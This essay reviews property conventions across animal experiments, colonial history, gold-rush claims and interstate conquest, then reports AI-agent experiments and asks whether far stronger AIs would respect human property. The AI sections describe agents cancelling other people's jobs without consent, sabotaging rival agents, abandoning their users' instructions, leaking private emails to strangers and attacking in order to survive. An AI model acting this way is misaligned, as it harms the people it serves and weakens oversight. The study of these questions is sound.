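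Fabbri and colleagues conclude that possession is a better cue than others, but their results are at least as informative about merit. Players who had earned only a colour, and held no tokens, coordinated on the rule that the marked player wins. They did so about as well as players who had earned the tokens, and better than players who had got the tokens by luck. People's ideas about who deserves a thing seem to help them settle who gets it. Fabbri and colleagues acknowledge that the students may have learned these ideas from living in a society with property law, but they think studies of young children suggest the ideas are partly innate.

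The slider version also bears on Grafen's argument about permanent losers. A player who was slow with the sliders would have been the intruder in most rounds. Intruders in that version still escalated no more often than intruders who got the role by bad luck. But a losing player in Rome only earned a little less money, while the losers in Grafen's argument lost their only chance to breed.

No player in this game could be stronger than another, since two players who escalated always did equally badly. The game corresponds to V = 50 and D = 100, so by Maynard Smith and Parker's threshold the ownership rule should fail once an intruder can win more than two fights in three. Running the same experiment with intruders above and below that threshold would be a direct and inexpensive test of the model.

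Mice can settle on an arbitrary rule too, if they have enough time with the same partner. *Mice in social conflict show rule-observance behavior enhancing long-term benefit* reports on 19 pairs that competed for a limited reward over 20 sessions. A light showed which of two zones, left or right, would give the reward. At first both mice went for both zones, but in many pairs one mouse later took the rewards on the left and the other took those on the right, without aggression. Some pairs never developed this rule.

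This rule gives each mouse a share, so neither becomes a permanent loser. The mice also met the same opponent every time, while the Roman students faced a random member of their group. Either difference could explain why many of the mice found a rule and the students with random colours mostly didn't.

### Property without a referee

Players in the hawk-dove game have two choices and no way to talk. *Further Towards a Theory of the Emergence of Property* (Wilson, 2015) draws its evidence from small laboratory economies in which strangers can talk to each other. In one, eight people each controlled the production of two fictitious goods, red and blue. An earlier version of the software had prevented players from interfering with what others produced or consumed. Kimbrough, Smith and Wilson removed that protection, so that property would exist only if the players created it. A shared sense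 of what belonged to whom emerged in some of these economies but not in others.

Wilson argues that weighing costs and benefits does not explain the difference, writing that "benefits and costs are only islands in the sea of property." He thinks people respect property because they share a sense of what is right. They could not put most of it into words, and they state a rule only when someone breaks it. He compares this to conversation, where nobody could list all the rules of polite talk but everyone recognises a bore.

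If Wilson is right, a rule could fail between two parties who would both benefit from it, because they saw the same act differently. His account is less clear about what happens when one party shares the other's sense of what is right but is strong enough to ignore it. The hawk-dove models make a definite prediction for that case, which may be wrong but can be tested.

In *The Supply Side Determinants of Territory and Conflict*, the economists Adamson and Kimbrough (2018) build a model on Kenneth Boulding's idea that a party's strength fades with distance, and add a fixed cost of entering a conflict. When they raised this cost in a laboratory game, players became more likely to hold exclusive territories, as the model had predicted.

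A fixed loss from starting a fight falls on the winner too, like the winner's injury in the model by Grewal and colleagues, so it could keep even an unbeatable party from going after a prize worth less than that loss. An owner can't count on this, though, because whatever makes a party stronger may also reduce what it loses by starting a fight.

Dictator games with taking go further by giving the weaker side no move at all. One player alone decides how much of the other's money to take. Fabbri and colleagues cite ample evidence that people in this position still respect the other player's property to some extent. As with the four-year-olds who left a partner's food alone, the reason could be concern for the other player, habit or a wish to behave decently in front of an experimenter. All of these depend on the taker's psychology, so we can't generalize the result from people to other kinds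 of stronger party.

### How large the gaps were

| Study | Gap in strength | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Umbers and colleagues, tawny dragons | Intruder larger by roughly 6 mm in 81 mm | Smaller residents won more often than larger intruders |
| Funnel-web spider in Kokko and colleagues' survey | Differences in size | Owners won only when the two were close in size |
| Kummer and Bachmann, baboons | Differences in rank | Lower-ranking rivals held back more when the female preferred her owner; the top two males did not follow this pattern |
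| Rillich and colleagues, crickets | Submissive resident against aggressive intruder | Residents often won after some minutes in a shelter |
| Jacques and Dill, zebra spiders | Not varied | Sitting spiders won 74 of 80 contests |
| DeScioli and Wilson, avatars | Not varied | First arrivals did better only where food was in patches |
| Fabbri and colleagues, hawk-dove game | None | Possessors escalated and intruders gave way more often than the reverse |
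| Dictator games with taking | The owner cannot respond | Takers showed some respect for the other's money |

The gap in strength in these contests is never close to large enough to leave the weaker side with no chance. Owners in the dictator games are helpless, but only because the rules give them no way to contest the taking, and only until the game ends. Outside the game, the taker and the owner have about the same strength and live under the same law.

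This gap would be hard to close with the methods used so far. To deter an intruder that wins 99 fights in 100 from fighting for the €1 prize used in Rome, the experimenters would have to take more than €99 from anyone who lost a fight, but their participants earned about €14 each. With smaller losses, the model predicts that the intruder takes the prize, and an experiment could test only whether people are kinder than the model assumes.

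## The historical record: property between peoples of unequal power

Experimenters cannot stage a contest over somebody's country that one side is almost sure to win. History contains many such contests, but the stronger side's fear of injury, its risk of punishment by others, its own need for the same rule and its concern for the owner usually changed together, which makes their effects hard to separate.

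### Buying land that a charter had already granted

The legal historian Stuart Banner shows in *How the Indians Lost Their Land* (2005) that English colonists in North America usually treated Indian tribes as the owners of their land and paid them for it, even though European monarchs had already granted the colonists that land by charter. Buying was cheaper than fighting people who could defend themselves. The tribes could also choose their allies, since Britain, France and Spain competed for their help.

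In Banner's account, almost every transfer of land involved both law and power, so purchase and conquest were not opposites. The colonists increasingly wrote the law. The British Crown banned private purchases of Indian land in 1763, and Congress did the same in 1790, so a tribe could still refuse to sell but had only one legal buyer.

The economists Anderson and McChesney (1994) asked in *Raid or Trade?* why purchase gave way to war when both sides usually do better by settling. In their model, each side compares the cost of fighting with the cost of bargaining. According to The American Conservative's summary, violence is more likely when one side has better weapons, and a deal is more likely when land rights are clear and other tribes recognise them.

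Suppose, to use an invented number, that a tract is worth 10 to the settlers. Their expected gain from a war is 10 times their chance of winning, minus the cost of the war. The most they would pay for a treaty is 10 minus that expected gain.

| | Settlers' chance of winning | Cost of war to the settlers | What war is worth to them | Most they would spend on a treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly matched sides | 50% | 3 | 2 | 8 |
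| Stronger settlers who do their own fighting | 95% | 1 | 8.5 | 1.5 |
| Stronger settlers with an army that others pay for | 95% | 0 | 9.5 | 0.5 |

If negotiating costs 1 before any money reaches the tribe, the evenly matched settlers can offer up to 7. The stronger settlers who fight for themselves can offer up to 0.5, and those with a free army gain more by taking the land. So as settlers grow stronger, they first pay less for land and later stop buying it. Wood (1992), in *The elasticity of force*, found that the US government used its military superiority to pay the tribes less for land in treaties.

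The dates fit the model too. Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio* reports that treaties far outnumbered battles in each decade from 1790 to 1840, and that battles outnumbered treaties over the next three decades. Until the Mexican War of the 1840s, settlers mostly had to seize Indian land on their own or with help from a local militia. After that war, they could lobby Washington to send a standing army, whose officers needed battles to win promotion. Battles became much more frequent after the Civil War, and Congress stopped making treaties with tribes in 1871.

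This is suggestive, but the army was not the only change. By the 1840s the frontier was reaching the Great Plains, where mounted peoples hunted over wide and overlapping ranges. Bargaining was becoming harder while fighting became cheaper. The model predicts more war from either change, so counts by decade can't separate their effects.

The count also includes treaties that were not willing sales. In 1803 President Thomas Jefferson wrote to the governor of Indiana Territory that he would be glad to see influential Indians run into debt at government trading posts, because they would then give up land to pay their debts.

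### The Cherokees in American courts

In *Johnson v. M'Intosh* (1823), the US Supreme Court ruled on two competing titles to land in Illinois, one from purchases from the tribes in the 1770s and the other from the federal government. The Court upheld the government's title. Chief Justice John Marshall wrote that "Conquest gives a title which the Courts of the conqueror cannot deny." According to Marshall, the European powers had accepted, to avoid wars with one another, that discovery gave the discovering nation the sole right to acquire land from its inhabitants. The Indians could go on living there but could sell only to that nation.

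The discovery rule resembles the bourgeois strategy. The first European power to arrive had the claim, and later ones were supposed to give way. The rule applied among European powers, which could hurt one another, and left out the people who had arrived thousands of years earlier.

A dispute with Georgia tested the Cherokees' remaining right to their land. By the late 1820s they had farms, a written constitution and a newspaper, and the United States had guaranteed their territory by treaty. Then prospectors found gold there, and Georgia declared that its laws applied. When Georgia jailed Samuel Worcester, a missionary who lived among the Cherokees without a state licence, he appealed to the Supreme Court. In *Worcester v. Georgia* (1832), the Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force on Cherokee land.

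The Cherokees won in the stronger side's own highest court, but the ruling did not save their land. Georgia kept Worcester in prison until the following January. President Andrew Jackson, who wanted the Cherokees to move west, did nothing to protect them from the state, which gave their land to white Georgians by lottery. In 1835 a small faction signed a treaty giving up all Cherokee land east of the Mississippi for $5 million. The elected Cherokee government protested, but the Senate ratified the treaty by a single vote. Soldiers rounded up most of the remaining Cherokees in 1838. By a common estimate, about 4,000 of some 16,000 died in the camps or on the way to what is now Oklahoma.

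Concern for the Cherokees nearly protected them. The Indian Removal Act of 1830 passed the House by only 102 votes to 97. The courts also tried to protect them, but the president controlled the soldiers who could have enforced the rulings.

Of the possible reasons to respect the Cherokees' property, the need for a common rule failed most instructively. Guive Assadi argues that breaking faith with the Cherokees made other tribes less willing to trust American offers and so worsened the later Indian wars. He is probably right, but the army and the settlers further west suffered the consequences, while Georgians got the land. White Georgians' property became no less secure, and neighbours respected a lottery winner's title to a Cherokee farm like any other. Everyone could see whom the rule excluded, so the people it protected had little to fear from the seizure.

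### Tasmania and princely India

In Tasmania hardly anything restrained the stronger side. British colonists arrived in 1803 and neither bought land nor made a treaty. They took the grasslands for sheep, and by the 1820s their clashes with Aboriginal people had become a war. In the 1830s the colonial government moved nearly all the surviving Aboriginal people to Flinders Island, where most of them died. Aboriginal Tasmanians had lost practically all their land, though their descendants still live in Tasmania.

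The events of the 1830s suggest that negotiation with the Tasmanians was possible, although Assadi thinks it was not, because they had no authorities to negotiate with. George Augustus Robinson, a government agent, persuaded the last groups to leave by travelling among them and making promises. George Arthur, the governor who fought the war, later said the first settlers had made a fatal error by not making a treaty.

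The colonists more likely saw too little to gain from negotiating. The Tasmanians killed more than 200 colonists but couldn't threaten the colony itself. No rival power wanted them as allies, and the colonists had convicts for labor. Critics in London could do little about a war on the other side of the world. In 1837 a parliamentary committee condemned the treatment of Aboriginal peoples, but by then it was too late.

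In India, Britain left about two-fifths of the territory under some 560 princes. Earlier, in the 1840s and 1850s, Governor-General Dalhousie had annexed several states whose rulers died without a natural heir, and in 1856 he annexed Awadh on the ground that its ruler governed badly. A large revolt broke out in 1857. Some dispossessed rulers joined it, while many princes who still had their thrones helped the British or stayed out. In 1858 Queen Victoria promised to respect the princes' rights as her own, and annexations almost stopped.

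After 1857 the British could still have taken any single Indian prince's state, but they had learned that doing so frightened the other princes, and that princes who felt safe were useful. This is the best historical case for the view that a strong party protects weaker owners to keep a wider order stable. But the princes had something to offer Britain, because they could raise soldiers and influence millions of subjects. They also lost much of their independence, since Britain controlled their foreign relations and placed its own officials at the larger courts.

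The princes kept some privileges even after the British left. When they handed over their states, India promised them annual payments and wrote the promise into its constitution. In 1971, when the princes no longer had armies or much else to bargain with, Parliament amended the constitution and stopped the payments.

### Claims in the California gold fields

When prospectors rushed to California in 1848, no law governed who could mine where. The American military governor had abolished the Mexican rules on mining rights and put nothing in their place. He couldn't have enforced new ones, because his soldiers earned $7 a month and deserted to look for gold. In *The California Gold Rush*, Umbeck (1977) treats the rush as a test of what people do when nobody owns a valuable resource.

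Nearly every miner in the California gold rush carried a gun, but observers reported little violence in 1848. Gold-bearing land was plentiful, and a miner who found a place crowded could move upstream. After tens of thousands more people came in 1849, miners began to hold meetings, fix the size of a claim and require each owner to keep working it. A majority vote had decided the terms in almost 200 of the agreements Umbeck collected.

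Umbeck's 1977 article explains the miners' agreements as contracts. As land rises in value, the gain from exclusive rights eventually exceeds the cost of negotiating and enforcing them. Umbeck mentions force only in a remark that, if miners were about equally good at shooting one another, the majority would also have won a fight. According to McDowell's *Gold Rushes Are All the Same* (2012), Umbeck's 1981 book made force the main explanation. In that account, a miner would fight for more land until the extra land was worth less than the mining time he lost by fighting. Because the miners could all foresee the result, they wrote it into their codes instead of fighting.

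One incident in the 1977 article supports both sides of this argument. The first men on a river bar had staked large claims that covered all of it. Newcomers soon far outnumbered them, called a meeting and voted to cut claims to forty feet. The owners had to submit to the larger group. But the miners still chose the new claims in order of arrival, even though this left a large crowd with nothing.

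John Sutter, who had no force to back his claim, did worse. Gold was first discovered at his sawmill. He claimed rights in the land under a treaty with local Indians and asked miners for up to half of their gold. His share dropped to a third, and he gave up collecting it after a party from Oregon refused to pay.

There are good objections to explaining the miners' rules by force alone. McDowell points out that a miner can't weigh being shot against time spent digging, because the harm isn't measured in lost working hours. Zerbe and Anderson (2001), in *Culture and Fairness in the Development of Institutions*, argue that miners agreed because shared ideas of fairness, including first come, first served, gave them focal points. McDowell doubts that shared values were specific enough. Owners in the eastern states could leave land idle and buy as much as they liked, but the miners chose very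 different rules.

She thinks that customs developed in 1848, before miners held any meetings, and that later codes built on them. Similar claims, based on first possession and continued use, appeared in Brazil in the 1980s and in rushes elsewhere among people who knew nothing of California. Her earlier article, *Real Property, Spontaneous Order, and Norms in the Gold Mines* (2004), explains that these customs lasted because each miner expected the others to defend their own claims, so challenging an owner was not worth the trouble. This is very close to the bourgeois rule.

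The rule protected little, though. McDowell compares an early claim to an armchair in a café, which a customer can keep during a short absence by leaving a coat on it. *Gold Rush Legacy* (Clay and Wright, 2012) examines 52 codes from 1850 to 1852. All of them fixed the size of a claim, and 42 required the owner to work it. Taking over an idle claim was legal and was the most common way to get one. Their *Order Without Law?* (2004) describes chronic insecurity and litigation. *Rule of Flesh and Bone* (Clowney, 2014) finds that violence was also more common than legal scholars have usually said.

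The peaceful order held among men who were roughly equal. Americans seldom fought one another over claims, but they drove out miners of other ethnic groups by force, and eight of the 52 codes restricted foreign miners. The rush was a catastrophe for California's Indians, whose population fell from roughly 150,000 in the mid-1840s to about 30,000 by 1870 through disease, hunger and killing. McDowell reports the same pattern in modern gold rushes, where there is little violence except between miners of different tribes or ethnicities.

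### Conquest between states

Johnson and Toft (2014), in *Bringing “Geo” Back into Politics*, apply the bourgeois model to international conflict. They expect states to defend the territory they hold and intruders to back down, provided that war does great harm, other territory is hard to find and the disputed territory is not too valuable.

Some of this conflicts with the models. Johnson and Toft find it remarkable that the strategy holds even when the cost of conflict exceeds the value of the prize, but in the hawk-dove game it is stable only under that condition. They also say that a shortage of alternative land favours the rule, whereas in Grafen's argument an intruder with nowhere else to go has the most reason to fight.

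In the year Russia annexed Crimea, they argued that Ukraine had not fought for it because ethnic Russians there were in effect the owners. They expected Ukrainians to back down in the east as well, and thought a full war most likely over the west of the country. But Ukraine fought for the east from 2014, and the heaviest fighting since Russia's full invasion in 2022 has been in the east and south.

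In a reply to Johnson and Toft in the same journal, Peter Turchin argued that states simply take land when the benefits exceed the costs. The United States, he noted, took California and New Mexico when internal fighting and Comanche raids had weakened Mexico. He judged that annexing eastern Ukraine would be too costly to be rational, but Russia declared the region annexed in 2022. *Russia is Still Fighting its War Against Ukraine* (Cecire 2026) describes Russia's demands as structurally unachievable by December 2026. Turchin may have been right about the cost but wrong to assume it would deter Russia.

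Ownership is in dispute in the war in Ukraine. *Putin's quest to reclaim 'historical Russian lands'* (Dickinson, 2026) describes how President Putin insists that Ukraine is historically Russian. When both sides see themselves as the owner, both fight under the bourgeois rule. *Grounds for Hope* (Toft) suggests that evolution may also have made people willing to defend territory when their losses would be heavy and they are unlikely to win. A stronger side that expects such resistance faces a larger loss than the defender's interests alone would suggest. Few states would have expected Ukraine to hold out for almost five years.

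Measures of conquest since 1945 differ according to what they count. The Economist, using the Correlates of War data, found no large conquest between the late 1970s and Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014, and reported that violent bids for territory had dropped from about one a year to almost none. The political scientist Dan Altman, who collected the data on those bids, has since counted 175 attempts at conquest between 1918 and 2024. According to the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026), a notice of his book *Taking Territory*, large conquests have become rarer but small ones have persisted. The usual method now is to seize a small area quickly and then try to avoid a war.

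If the owner's threat to fight protects a border, one would expect small seizures. A war to recover a few villages may harm the owner more than losing them, so the threat deters small seizures less effectively than it deters conquest of the whole country.

Many scholars credit the fall in large conquests since 1945 to a norm against taking territory. *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* (2020), an earlier article by Altman, questions this, because attempts to take parts of states stayed far more common than scholars had thought. Nuclear weapons and standing alliances date from the same period and may also help explain the fall. RealClearWorld's *Conquest Is Back* (2025) presents the norm as fundamental but weakening, and warns that more wars of conquest may follow if Russia keeps Ukrainian land, especially if other states recognise the transfer. Assadi attributes the same fear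 to the rest of America in the case of Alaska.

The dispute over Greenland, a semi-autonomous island that belongs to Denmark, involved a much larger gap in strength. Denmark could not have held the island against the United States. In January 2026 President Trump ruled out taking it by force, according to the International Bar Association's *Greenland crisis to have significant implications for international order*, and the two countries reached a deal in September. Chatham House's *Denmark’s Greenland deal with Trump is a victory for diplomacy over bullying* (2026) credits Denmark with rallying other countries and addressing the underlying American interests. In the model's terms, this raised the penalty from outsiders and lowered the value of taking the island. The United States already had the right to run military bases there, so owning it would have added less than it seemed to.

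### How far these cases carry over to AI

Seizures are overrepresented in the history that people remember. Few books describe the years in which a large country left a small neighbour alone, just as field workers rarely record an intruder that sees an owner and turns away. So we can't use the cases above to estimate how often the strong take from the weak, but they are better evidence of which protections failed.

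All of the stronger groups had rivals or internal divisions, and weaker owners depended on those rivals and divisions to keep their property. Tribes east of the Mississippi lost much of their bargaining power after the War of 1812, when Britain stopped being a possible ally, and Congress passed the Indian Removal Act in 1830. Denmark had partners that the United States wanted to keep. Human owners facing much stronger AIs would be in Denmark's position if some AIs or institutions of comparable strength had reasons to side with them, and in the Tasmanians' position if none did.

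Being under the same law as a stronger people seems to matter less than having that law enforced on one's behalf. Colonial governors declared the Tasmanians to be under British law, but this did not protect their land. The Cherokees won in court and were still forced off theirs. The miners' codes worked without a state because the people bound by each code were also the people who would defend it.

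Humans would have one advantage that these comparisons leave out, because AIs would start out inside a legal system that humans wrote, while most conquerors brought their own law. The closest parallel is the East India Company, which first traded in Bengal with the permission of the Mughal emperors. In 1765, after defeating the emperor's forces, it took over Bengal's taxes under a grant in his name, and it kept striking coins in the name of a Mughal emperor until 1835. The British exiled the last emperor to Burma in 1858.

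## Tests on existing AI systems

AI agents already work with things that belong to people. Most are language models, the systems behind chatbots, connected to tools that let them run code, send messages or make bookings. They increasingly share calendars, budgets and software projects with other people's agents, where one agent can take what another is using or leave it alone.

Language models judge ownership roughly as people do. In *Who Owns That?*, Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked 108 people in China and 24 versions of language models to divide 100 points among the claimants in 42 disputes. On average, a model's answers were about as close to a person's as two people's answers were to each other, though the models agreed with each other more than people did.

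Models and people differed over first possession, among other things. In one dispute, someone uncovers a piece of amber, a wave carries it off before they can pick it up, and someone else finds and takes it. The typical person gave the second finder all 100 points, much as the court in *Pierson v. Post* held that pursuit without control gives no title. One group of models gave the second finder about 70 points and another only about 40. In other disputes, models gave a later holder about 16 more points when others recognised that holder as the owner, while human participants gave slightly fewer. A system that reasons this way might accept a seizure more readily once others had accepted it. But the disputes also differed in other ways, and Xiao and colleagues caution that it is untested whether such judgements guide what a model does.

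### Cues and conventions

A convention needs some difference between the parties, and copies of the same model often have none. *DPBench* (2026) tests this with a puzzle from computer science, in which diners around a table each need two forks but there is only one fork per diner. If everyone picks up one fork at the same moment, nobody can eat. Five copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash got stuck this way in 90% of runs, while diners that chose at random got stuck in 13%. The problem nearly disappeared when the instructions made the diners differ in some way, or when the diners could exchange several rounds of messages.

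An arbitrary number can supply the difference between agents that a convention relies on. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), each of nine agents chose where to send a request, and the group could complete up to eight jobs if they spread their requests well. Some groups got no number, some got one number shared by all nine agents, and in others each agent got its own.

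| Model | Jobs completed with no number | With one shared number | With a different number each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |

A third model, Haiku, made the same choice whatever number it saw. The numbers that helped had nothing to do with the jobs, like Maynard Smith and Parker's uncorrelated asymmetry. But under the bourgeois rule an intruder gives way to an owner it recognises as having the better claim, and these agents couldn't do that because each saw only its own number. There seems to be no published test of language models in a hawk-dove game with an owner and an intruder.

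The nearest substitute for a test of ownership conventions is the Battle of the Sexes, a game in which two players want to do the same thing but disagree about which. People who play it repeatedly often learn to take turns. *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023) reports that the models of the time coordinated badly. In *FAIRGAME* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet coordinated almost perfectly by the end of repeated play, while Llama 3.1 405B stayed mostly uncoordinated. These results don't show that any model learned to take turns, because two players can coordinate perfectly even if the same one gets its way every time.

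Older AI agents, which learned by trial and error from rewards, could also fall into fixed roles. In *Deep Learning Agents Trained For Avoidance Behave Like Hawks And Doves* (2025), two such agents had to reach their targets without colliding. Whichever agent found its target first during training learned to go straight there, and the other learned to go around that agent.

Language models can also form conventions in larger groups. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) tested groups of 24 copies of one model. Two copies at a time each picked a letter from a list of ten, gaining points if they matched and losing points if they didn't. Each copy had a record of its last five meetings but no information that it belonged to a group. With three of the four models, all the copies were using the same letter by about the fifteenth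 round, while the fourth and oldest model took longer.

Ashery and colleagues then added agents that always used a different letter. In a similar experiment with people, a committed minority of about 25% had been enough to change everyone's choice. With language models, the share needed ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and the letter the population had started with. Some populations of Llama 3.1 abandoned their letter without outside pressure.

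So a convention among AI agents may be much easier or much harder to overturn than one among people, and it would be difficult to predict which. But the experiment can't show whether an agent would keep to a convention against its own interest, because all the letters were worth the same. No agent gained by breaking the convention, just as no driver gains by driving on the wrong side of the road.

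### Agents that share a workspace

In one simulation in *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026), between 4 and 16 researchers each had an agent and shared an overnight computing budget that was too small for everyone's jobs. Any agent could cancel or shrink another researcher's running job. Agents based on GPT and Qwen models did this without consent an average of 3.9 to 7.1 times per run. Claude Sonnet 5 did it 0.59 times per run, and Claude Opus 5 never did.

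Runs in which agents interfered usually completed more valuable work, so the agents that held back gave up some of that value. A Claude model decided whether the other side had consented, and Paliskara and colleagues did not check its decisions against human ones. This matters because the Claude models came out best in the comparison.

In another simulation, agents booked appointments for patients at a full clinic, where an urgent patient could be seen in time only if an agent moved a routine patient to another day. When Opus 5's agents missed an urgent patient's deadline, they had mostly booked a later day and left the existing appointment in place. This looks like respect for whoever booked first, taken further than the clinic wanted, though it could also be general caution about changing things. With a few extra instructions, including one not to accept any substitute for a same-day visit,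 the share of cases in which Opus 5 got the urgent patient seen and the other patient rebooked rose from 70.5% to 95.3%.

Groups of agents usually did worse than a single agent acting for everybody. In the computing simulation, teams of Opus 5 agents that could message each other achieved 30% of the best possible result, compared with 64% for a single Opus 5 agent. In a third simulation, four agents competed to get their changes into a shared program before a deadline. Left to themselves, Opus 5 agents secured 81% of the achievable value, but they secured 97% when they had a team lead, a fixed order of priority and a decision about which change to drop. Agents that did not work out a good order themselves could follow one they were given.

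Agents with incompatible instructions behaved worse. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which three copies of a model each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language. None knew about the others at first. All the models Anthropic tried soon mistook the others' work for deliberate obstruction and began to sabotage it, for example by disabling the other agents' accounts or running scripts that kept killing their programs. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs ended by force or not at all. With the newer Mythos 5, 98% of 120 runs ended in a truce.

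In some of the Mythos runs, one agent locked the others out and later reversed this. During the lockout, that agent was like a side that is certain to win, so these runs come close to showing a stronger party giving way. But the rivals were copies of itself working for the same company, and its power lasted minutes or hours.

A truce between agents doesn't necessarily protect the people they work for. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents agreed to settle their dispute over the code by testing which version of the program performed best. In the run Anthropic describes, the agent writing in Rust thought such a test would favour it. It won, and the other two gave up their claim to the code and abandoned their users' instructions.

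Agents also have to respect limits on what they may use or hand over. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), people who did not own the agents asked them to run commands, transfer data and retrieve private emails. The agents carried out most of these requests, including disclosing 124 email records, and refused only those that looked openly suspicious. The contest models do not include this kind of failure, in which an owner loses something because the agent is too obliging to a stranger.

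### When taking is a matter of survival

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, built a simulated world in which agents lose energy at every step and disappear when they run out. In the harshest version, two agents stood next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no other energy source in sight. Either agent could share its energy with the other or attack, removing the other agent and taking its energy.

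GPT-4o attacked in 83% of trials and two Gemini 2.5 models in 50%. The other GPT models and both Claude models never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83% of trials. The percentages are consistent with six trials per model, so small differences between models mean little. The attackers' situation resembles the one Grafen thought would lead an animal to fight, because an agent that held back would soon have nothing anyway. But several models in the same position did not attack.

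The models' behavior depended heavily on the wording of the instructions. When the instructions described the situation as a game, GPT-4o's attack rate fell from 83% to 17%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped attacking. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar effect in the prisoner's dilemma. The larger models cooperated almost every time when the two options were named "Cooperate" and "Defect". When the options were renamed "Circle" and "Square", all four models gave mixed and erratic answers, though the game was otherwise the same. Their cooperation depended on familiar words, so it might not carry over to a situation that training had not covered.

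### Unequal strength

Few experiments give one AI agent more power than another. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) is the clearest. Four copies of a model draw on a shared pool that starts at 120 and doubles after every round, to a maximum of 120. Each agent earns a third of what it takes plus a quarter of what all four leave behind. In one version, the agents are equal. In another, a "boss" chooses last, after seeing what the others took. In the third, a "king" chooses last and may take everything that remains. The table shows how many of five runs lasted the full 12 rounds.

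| Model | Equal agents | With a boss | With a king |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| GPT-5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| o3 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The others could neither resist the king nor punish it, as in the jungle model of Piccione and Rubinstein. Yet, as in Muthoo's account, the king had good reason to hold back. Suppose the other three take 15 each. A king that also takes 15 earns 20, and the pool refills. A king that takes the remaining 75 earns 25 and ends the game, so it gives up 20 in every later round for an extra 5 now. As king, GPT-4o mini took 96% of what was left and ended the game in the first round. In a separate test, it had correctly worked out how much an agent could take without running the pool down. Self-interest can therefore fail to protect weaker parties even when it favours restraint and the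 stronger party can do the arithmetic.

In the successful runs that Borah shows in detail, the GPT-4o and o3 kings also abandoned their restraint at the end, taking little until the last round and then a large share. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) found a similar effect in a game where each side could attack or hold. Conflict broke out in 65% of games under the basic rules and in every game when the number of rounds was finite. Letting the agents communicate reduced conflict to 42.5% of games.

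Borah's pool belonged to nobody, so a king that emptied it was greedy but did not break an ownership rule. Agents did own property in an earlier simulation, described in *Artificial Leviathan* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2024). Nine copies of GPT-3.5 each started with some land and food, and could farm, trade or rob each other. A victim could either submit permanently to the robber in return for protection or resist, with a chance of winning that depended on the two agents' strength scores. Over 85 runs, robbery fell from 39% of actions at first to 4% once everyone had submitted to a single agent.

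That peace did not rest on respect for ownership, because an agent that had submitted could no longer refuse when its superior robbed it. Strength also gave only a modest advantage. An agent one standard deviation above average would beat one equally far below average only 60% of the time. Dai and colleagues varied how widely strength was spread, along with other traits, and found that most of these changes had little connection with how much the agents robbed, traded or farmed. They counted robberies across the whole group, so their results don't show whether strong agents spared weak ones.

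Telling a model that it is strong may be a poor test of how a strong model would behave. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) varied the quality of each side's alternatives in price negotiations and the time pressure each side faced. These differences had little effect on how the models bargained. Sellers in a weak position still opened with very high prices, and o4-mini made its largest concessions as a buyer when it held the advantage. In the bargaining games of *The Illusion of Rationality* (2025), the stronger side was the more capable model, and Gemini 2.5 Pro consistently got more than weaker models did.

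There seems to be no experiment in which one AI agent holds something, another arrives later, and the researchers vary the newcomer's chance of winning. Such a test would be easy to build with language models, because the losses can be points instead of the €99 penalty that made it impractical with students in Rome. But losing points may not deter a model as a real loss would, and GPT-4o's behaviour changed when it read that it was in a game. The researchers could also stop or retrain either agent. If a model spared a weaker owner, they couldn't tell whether it did so for that reason or would still do so when nobody could stop it.

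## Would a stronger AI protect human property to protect its own?

An AI that nobody could stop might still leave human property alone if robbing humans would put its own property at risk. The economist Robin Hanson suggested this in the 2009 Overcoming Bias post *Prefer Law to Values*. He compared humans among vastly more capable robots to people choosing a country to retire to. Retirees have few skills to offer, so they mostly need the locals to respect their property. Hanson thought humans could have a long and prosperous future if the robots kept the peace with them under the same law they used among themselves.

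In an essay last revised in January 2026, Guive Assadi tries to explain why the robots would keep using the same law. Assadi works at Mechanize, a company that sells AI labs simulated environments for training models. He proposes that AIs with lasting goals of their own should be free to earn wages and own property, and he expects such AIs to end up with most of the world's property. Salib and Goldstein make a similar proposal but assume that AIs will want to buy human labour. Assadi's argument is meant to hold even if humans produce nothing.

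### Why robbing humans would set a bad example

An AI's property is useful to it only while other AIs leave it alone and keep working and investing. In the AXRP interview, Assadi imagines humans as the weakest group, with A, B and C AIs above them in rising order of ability. If the stronger AIs robbed the humans, the A AIs would see that they might be next. They may be useful now, but better AIs will eventually make them obsolete, and they will then live off their savings as the humans did. Even the C AIs would have reason to worry if they employed or traded with A AIs.

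AIs wouldn't have to like humans for this to work. Assadi considers an AI that wants only paperclips. It would rather turn the whole world into paperclips, but a revolt might fail. It could also work, invest and buy paperclips with its earnings, and it would choose whichever course it expected to yield more paperclips.

Assadi also doubts that property depends on human instinct. Hunter-gatherers expect a successful hunter to share the kill, and they ridicule, ostracise and sometimes murder one who refuses. Large societies protect property anyway because complex economies fail without it. Assadi may go too far, since the four-year-olds who left a partner's food alone seem to have had some sense of ownership, although they may have learned it by growing up in a society with property.

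His main evidence that robbery can wreck an economy comes from Russia between 1918 and 1921, when the Bolsheviks nationalised industry and seized crops from peasants. Industrial output fell by 80%, the grain harvest by 40%, and the population of Moscow and Petrograd by almost 60%. The First World War and the civil war caused some of this damage. The Bolsheviks also threatened nearly everybody's property, whereas Georgia took land only from the Cherokees, and white Georgians' titles stayed secure. The Russian case is therefore good evidence that general insecurity of property is ruinous, but weak evidence that robbing one group makes everyone insecure.

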